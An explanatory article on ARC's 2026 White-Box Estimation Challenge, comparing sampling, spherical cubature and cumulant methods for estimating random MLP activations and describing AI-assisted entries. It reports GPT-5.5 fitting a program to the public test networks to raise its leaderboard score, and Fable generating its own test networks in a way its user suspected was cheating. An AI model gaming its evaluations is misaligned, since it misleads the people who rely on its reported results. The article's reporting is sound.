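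Physicists are used to systems that behave typically, so they may need practice at looking for exceptions, and a single XOR gate is enough to practice on. If both inputs come from the same fair bit, they always agree, and the gate always outputs 0. The gate-by-gate method treats the inputs as independent and estimates a probability of one half that the output is 1. The physicist should then say what advice would correct the estimate. Here the advice is just that the two inputs are the same bit, but in a large circuit it has to be short enough to be worth using.

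The machine learning researcher's exercise comes from ARC's June 2026 overview, in which Winer considers the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average. If you check 1,000 of the numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, their total is 40. A sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator uses a default value of zero for the unchecked numbers, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Someone who trains networks will probably find the first answer more natural, because machine learning depends on generalising from examples.

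## Can people contribute without the training, with AI's help?

In late May 2026, ARC opened a contest to anyone who wanted to improve on its algorithm for random MLPs. Entrants could use as much help from AI as they liked, and they didn't have to understand the code that a large language model (LLM) wrote for them. ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it was very confident better methods existed, and that it also wanted to see what LLMs could do with a problem that has a clear numerical target.

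The contest therefore tests whether people can contribute without the years of mathematical training that most of ARC's researchers have had. The test is imperfect because many entrants used pseudonyms and few have said what they studied.

### The task and the score

Each entrant submits a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average value of each neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The organisers, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd, compare the predictions with averages from about a billion runs. They measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, so a faster computer gives no advantage. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling.

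In Phase 1, the score for each network was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program used, with shares below 10% counted as 10%. Lower scores were better. A pure sampler gains nothing from extra runs, because doubling the runs halves the error but doubles the share of the budget. One entrant tested two versions of a sampler that scored 2.74 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.75 × 10⁻⁷, although one used 3.7 times as much compute as the other. To do better, an entrant had to learn more from each run, use less compute per run, or do without runs.

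| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Ordinary runs the budget would pay for | About 65,000 | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |
| Closing date | 17 June | 31 July | 17 October |
| Prize money | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

ARC used random networks even though it cares about trained ones. With trained networks, entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a predictor to examples, and mechanistic methods would struggle to beat that predictor.

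When Phase 2 opened, the organisers were still re-running Phase 1 entries on new networks to decide the prizes. One participant expected them to announce the Phase 2 winners on 15 November, but no results for either phase seem to have appeared, so the evidence so far comes from the public Phase 1 leaderboard and entrants' own write-ups.

### Why sampling did well in Phase 1

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's cumulant method, combined with learned networks that took the cumulant estimates as input. ARC thought LLMs had helped produce many of these entries, but knew little about how much they had helped.

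AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced a network four times as deep. With the deeper network, the best methods became mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the Phase 2 network wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The change in the best methods fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture that their algorithm's error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, for L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K. L/n is 1/32 in the warm-up, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. With K = 3, the error should therefore be 64 times as large in Phase 1 as in the warm-up, and then fall by a factor of 512 in Phase 2.

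The security engineer jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, measured how deep a network must be before sampling overtakes a simple analytic method given the same compute. Sampling caught up by about 24 layers at width 64, but not before 48 layers at width 1,024. The two methods were almost exactly equal on the Phase 1 network. He later surveyed other entrants' methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026).

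Sampling entries could still be far ahead in Phase 1 because the analytic method uses only about as much compute as 512 runs at width 256. A sampler could use the rest of the budget for more runs to reduce its error, while the analytic method's error stayed the same. The scoring rule also gave no extra credit for using less than 10% of the budget.

The better sampling entries didn't choose their inputs at random. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles every output. The average over Gaussian inputs is therefore the average over all directions, multiplied by a known constant. The remaining task is to choose a good set of directions to average over, which is called spherical cubature.

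The average of x² over a circle of radius 1 is 1/2. Averaging x² at two random points could give almost any answer between 0 and 1, but the points at north, east, south and west give 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average exactly 1/2. For x⁴, the same four points still give 1/2, but the true average is 3/8. The set that skibidi toilet used has 66,048 directions in 256 dimensions and gives the exact average for every polynomial up to degree 5. It comes from the mathematics of error-correcting codes.

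On 100 new networks, this entry had a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ while using 41% of the budget. skibidi toilet reports that a low-compute version of ARC's cumulant method has an error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ on such networks. A more accurate version has an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ but uses three times the budget.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, described a similar entry with an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Its score was 4.2 times better than that of plain sampling. Both programs still run the network on a list of inputs and generalise from the results, so their main step is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, even though the list is fixed in advance.

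### An entrant who left the research to AI

An entrant with the user name violeta left almost all of the research, including the ideas and experiments, to AI models. In the warm-up, violeta ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a loop and told it to start from the third-order version of ARC's algorithm. After the score suddenly improved, violeta asked a different model to check the work, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. This can raise a program's leaderboard rank without improving its estimates for new networks. Violeta then banned fitting to the tests and added checks on later versions.

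In Phase 1, violeta used Anthropic's Fable to generate ideas and direct GPT agents. Fable began generating its own test networks, and violeta couldn't tell whether this was a legitimate way to collect data or another way to cheat. Violeta allowed it only for collecting data and required all scores to come from a separate evaluator running on 100 remote machines. OpenAI's newer model, Sol, allowed much more use for the same subscription price, but violeta doesn't remember it finding any significant improvement on its own.

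Violeta also tried to use the models to create lessons, to learn more about what the work involved, but decided this would be unfruitful. That makes Violeta the clearest case of someone who tried to contribute without the learning described in the previous section. Violeta's background is unknown, so this case doesn't show that someone with no mathematics could do the same.

The models tried both main approaches. At depth 32, their best analytic method had an error of 4.69 × 10⁻⁵, while their sampling method had an error of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 17 times lower. The version that tracked fourth-order cumulants had the highest error, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The 4.69 × 10⁻⁵ figure is more believable because it is close to skibidi toilet's estimate for the low-compute cumulant method.

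Violeta also published a list of 69 ideas that had failed, with the measurement that ruled out each one. Such lists are rare in contests because contests don't award prizes for failed methods. In another experiment, increasing the number of runs from 4,096 to 32,768 cut the sampler's error from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, close to the eightfold reduction expected if random error were the only problem. Another entrant's analysis had assumed this without testing it, and jamesrahenry listed the test among the write-up's most useful results.

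Claude wrote the part of the write-up that contains these figures, with a warning to treat any number in the prose as unverified until recalculated from the raw data. The warning was justified because three of the project's programs had averaged three repeated estimates and counted all the remaining error as bias, although averaging leaves a third of the random variance. This could make an unbiased method look biased, and at least one experiment got the wrong verdict.

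### When a good result is not what it seems

Other entrants and the organisers had similar trouble telling real progress from apparent progress. The top two scores on the public leaderboard were about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, far better than any published method could explain. The organisers removed both at the end of Phase 1, and one of the entrants reappeared in the middle of the table.

In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is very unlikely by chance. The organisers replied that they run every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, so they can compare the two. Even without cheating, scores on the public networks may be too high. According to jamesrahenry, a participant found that those 50 networks were unusually easy, to a degree expected about once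 in 500 draws.

The operation counter had faults too. An entrant called mliston found that it didn't count the additions in one kind of operation, which roughly doubled the computation a program could do within the limit. Mliston reported the fault and declared the resulting top-ten score invalid. For Phase 2, AIcrowd required programs to do all their computation through the counter and banned compiled code, parallel processes and any other way around it. It also cut the number of submissions from 50 a day to 10, which makes it harder to fit a program to the leaderboard by trial and error.

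People can also mislead themselves about which parts of their method matter. The entrant keenanpepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained a neural network to do the estimation, using about 500,000 random MLPs. Roughly ninety experiments went into the mechanism at the centre of the design, which accounted for 61% of the computation. Keenanpepper later found that removing it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure. A better check would have been to remove each part of the finished program and see what changed.

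Claims to have explained a network are even harder to check. Christiano wrote in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* that explaining the tiny trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection would be a huge milestone. A contest entrant replied with a summary, written by Fable, of a tool that supposedly does this. The evidence offered for the 432-parameter network is that the tool's accuracy figure, 95.3019%, exactly matches the one obtained by sampling.

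That match proves little by itself. If you sort a sample of a network's mistakes into types and add up the counts, you always get the original total, whether or not you know why the network made those mistakes. The tool may do more than this, but its code was private, so other readers couldn't check.

### The prize for a good idea

ARC offers a separate prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, where the best score earns $50,000. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the idea prize goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding of how to estimate random MLPs. ARC expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods.

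ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or LLM-written code that nobody can follow. It would still consider a sampling method based on an interesting observation about the network's structure. Entrants may use LLMs freely, but they must disclose how much they used them and label any explanation they haven't checked. If ARC finds dubious claims stated with confidence, it may skip the entry.

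One Phase 1 entry, from a group called Team Puffi, had a good idea but did not score well. The group adapted a method that cosmologists use to account for density variations larger than the region they can survey. In a neural network, the group used it to track up to four patterns in which the covariances change together. The algorithm rebuilds the fourth-order cumulants from these patterns at each layer, so it never stores the enormous full table.

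According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order algorithm, and by 48% compared with the fourth-order one while using roughly a two-hundredth of the compute. The error nearly tripled when the group switched off the new part, so the improvement came from the idea. The method was still about eight times less accurate than spherical cubature on the same networks.

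| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, for comparison | Random inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| violeta | Improved sampling | 27 | 2.7 |
| skye_nygaard | Spherical cubature | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| skibidi toilet | Spherical cubature | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | Cumulants and shared patterns | 27 | 17 |
| keenanpepper | Learned network | 150 | 20 |
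| ednacob | Unpublished in August | 0.4 | 0.2 |

(The figures for skibidi toilet come from new networks and most of the others from the public set, so small differences mean little.)

Violeta's sampler and Team Puffi's mechanistic entry had almost the same error, but the sampler scored six times better because it used much less of the budget. The mechanistic entry is more interesting by ARC's criteria. Team Puffi also submitted a cubature entry, which scored 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the team could pursue both a good score and an interesting method.

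Some entrants produced theorems as well as programs. An entrant called kaileh57 proved that, in a standard approximation for very wide networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the usual cubature set by more than about 0.023%. The proof comes with a computer-checked calculation. Yet ednacob's entry, which led the public table after the removals, had about one-fifth the error of the cubature entries. Since the theorem doesn't cover methods that adapt to each network, jamesrahenry suspected that ednacob had found one.

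In nearly all the late write-ups, entrants disclosed that LLM agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. The entrant andrei_bulzan, whose 82-page report is linked in *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, used billions of tokens and never edited a line of code in the usual programming software, yet scored 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, about the same as skibidi toilet. So entrants no longer need to write code themselves to get a competitive score. It is less clear whether they can do without mathematics, because somebody still had to choose which results to trust, and the write-ups rarely separate the person's judgement from the model's. Only about twenty of the 311 entrants published their methods, and they may not be typical.

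### What ARC hopes to automate

ARC is also trying to use more AI in its own research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that LLMs can increasingly automate the technical part of the research. At the time, this automation took the form of researchers working with extensive AI assistance. He wanted to hire an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools, make the use of AI more systematic, and get access to models and computing power. On its hiring page, ARC invites expressions of interest in a related job, automation engineer, without saying whether or when it would hire anyone.

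AI's results in mathematics this year make the plan look realistic. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input. The bound of 186 on gaps between primes, which Weijie Su discussed with Han, is especially relevant because a statistician used an AI model to get this new result in number theory. But a statistician is far from untrained, and both problems had exact statements and answers that other people could check.

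ARC now has a similar result of its own. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. This version says that some mechanistic method is always strictly better than sampling. A sampler's expected squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of its errors after one run, two runs, three runs and so on grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The conjecture was that a mechanistic method could always keep this sum finite, which requires its error to fall faster than sampling's by roughly a logarithmic factor.

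Hilton and colleagues found methods that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. However, in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture and proved that it was one. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling, is still open. ARC's researchers have been finding counterexamples to proposals with pen and paper since 2022. The model did the same kind of work, but it started from a conjecture that ARC had already made precise.

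Christiano expects AI to have more trouble with the earlier conceptual work. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines a period in which existing alignment methods have failed and developers urgently need new ones. He thinks that AI systems' strategic decisions and conceptual research may still be "slop" then, optimised to look good in the short term. Even if the systems are very capable, people may not understand their solutions in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust and use them. He gives this forecast about a hypothetical crisis as a reason to do the conceptual work now.
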